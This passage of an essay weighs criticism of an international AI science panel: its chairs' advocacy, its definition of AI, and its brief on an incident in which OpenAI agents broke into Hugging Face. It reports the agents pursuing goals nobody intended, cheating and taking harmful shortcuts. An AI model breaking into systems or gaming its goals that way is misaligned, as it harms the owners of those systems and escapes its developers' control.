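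Bengio defended this division of roles to the AFP reporter, saying that he, Ressa and many of their colleagues take part in policy debates outside the panel because scientists' voices matter there. A rule that silenced them would deprive the public of well-informed opinions, and it would probably deter some of the best candidates from serving. Members would also still hold their opinions. A reader who knows that Bengio supports a prohibition can check whether the reports exaggerate the risks that would justify it, which is harder when a chair keeps his views private.

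A chair also cannot decide alone what a report says. Ressa called the preliminary report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people had to agree on it and the most contested findings needed the most evidence. These requirements give some protection against one member's enthusiasm, but less against a chair's influence over which subjects the group takes up first.

The case against speaking out is that audiences do not separate a scientist's role on a panel from his role as an advocate. When Bengio addresses the Security Council two days after his panel publishes a brief on loss of control, listeners cannot easily tell the panel's findings from his own opinions. The IPCC had the same problem with Pachauri's remarks about meat. Kotcher's experiment suggests that advocacy generally does a scientist little harm, but can do some when the policy is unpopular. A ban on a technology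 in which companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars will have determined opponents.

The governments that opposed the panel have so far not publicly used Bengio's signatures against it. The United States objected before the members had elected him co-chair, and its objections were about the UN, so it would be hard to argue that his advocacy lost the panel American support. The clearest attack on the panel for its chair's opinions came from a critic who wants AI companies held more accountable.

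A reasonable compromise would let chairs explain the evidence and give a personal opinion when asked, provided they labelled it as personal, as Ressa did. Until their terms ended, they would not sign on to campaigns about questions that their own reports assess. Bengio would lose some influence for three years, but other prominent scientists could support campaigns for a prohibition, and the panel has only two co-chairs.

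### The missing developers

The critic Eryk Salvaggio argued in July that the panel's definition of AI hides the people who make the technology. Salvaggio compares it with earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU AI Act restored only the second. The panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and mentions neither objectives nor designers.

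He traces this partly to Bengio, whose work on existential risk he says depends on describing AI as if it were a person. He adds that such warnings are free advertising for the companies because they make the products sound powerful. That may be true of some warnings, but Bengio has called for stopping the development of the most powerful systems, which would be unlikely to help companies sell them.

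Salvaggio is right that the wording changed, but the change probably does not weaken accountability. The EU AI Act also leaves out "human-defined" and still imposes duties on developers, because a law can define a product in one article and assign responsibility for it in another. There is also good reason to leave the phrase out, since a definition that covered only intended goals would poorly describe systems like the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which pursued goals that nobody at OpenAI had intended to give them.

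The panel answers part of the charge in its own text, as Salvaggio admits, by calling design and deployment decisions "the primary drivers of harm". At the launch, Bengio said that the technology "is not some God-given thing" and that people develop it under rules and incentives that society can change. The passage on design decisions is on page 38, so readers who stop at the definition on page 11 may not know that the panel holds people responsible.

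His complaint about examples is harder to answer. He writes that the panel illustrates AI's harms mostly with language models, the technology behind chatbots, and its benefits with other kinds of AI. If so, readers may credit chatbots with benefits that come from specialised medical tools. There are exceptions, such as the AI tutor that improved pupils' practice results, but a panel that promises balance should say which technology produced each benefit.

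### Who overlooked the precautions

Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson make a related complaint about the September brief. They object to how little attention it gives to liability, and question why the panel chose this incident and treated the break-in as a problem peculiar to AI agents. They would call it corporate misbehaviour, since in their view the system did what its makers had built it to do. In their account, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its norms weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result.

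They also object to language that gives the agents motives. For example, the panel writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group. The panel explains that it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". This is a direct reply to the charge that the panel excuses companies. But UN News told its readers that some agents had opted to "sacrifice" themselves for the group, and left out the panel's explanation, including the point about corporate choices.

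The press release is an even better example of what worries these critics. In it, the panel says the immediate lesson of the incident is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", but not who overlooked them. The IPCC authors interviewed in the Örebro study also described leaving out who was responsible as a way to avoid prescribing policy. But the rule allows statements of fact, including which company skipped a precaution. The panel names OpenAI in the brief's title, so it was not trying to hide the company, but a sentence saying who overlooked the practices would have served readers better.

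Tucker and his colleagues overstate the conflict between the two explanations. OpenAI could be at fault for training agents whose behaviour it could not predict, and a regulator would want to know about both the fault and the behaviour.

The critics also argue that liability is enough reason to act, without relying on disputed predictions of catastrophe. The panel itself reports that some experts find human extinction plausible, others dismiss it, and no reliable estimate exists. The critics have a good case for an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, since a large company can pay for the damage and so has a reason to prevent it.

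Liability is weaker for much larger harms. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. It would not pay $10 billion to remove the risk, although society would gain ten times that. The panel mentions this difficulty when it asks who would cover losses too large for a single firm. A neutral brief could have set out both cases at equal length, so that a government could see that liability suits the first much better than the second.
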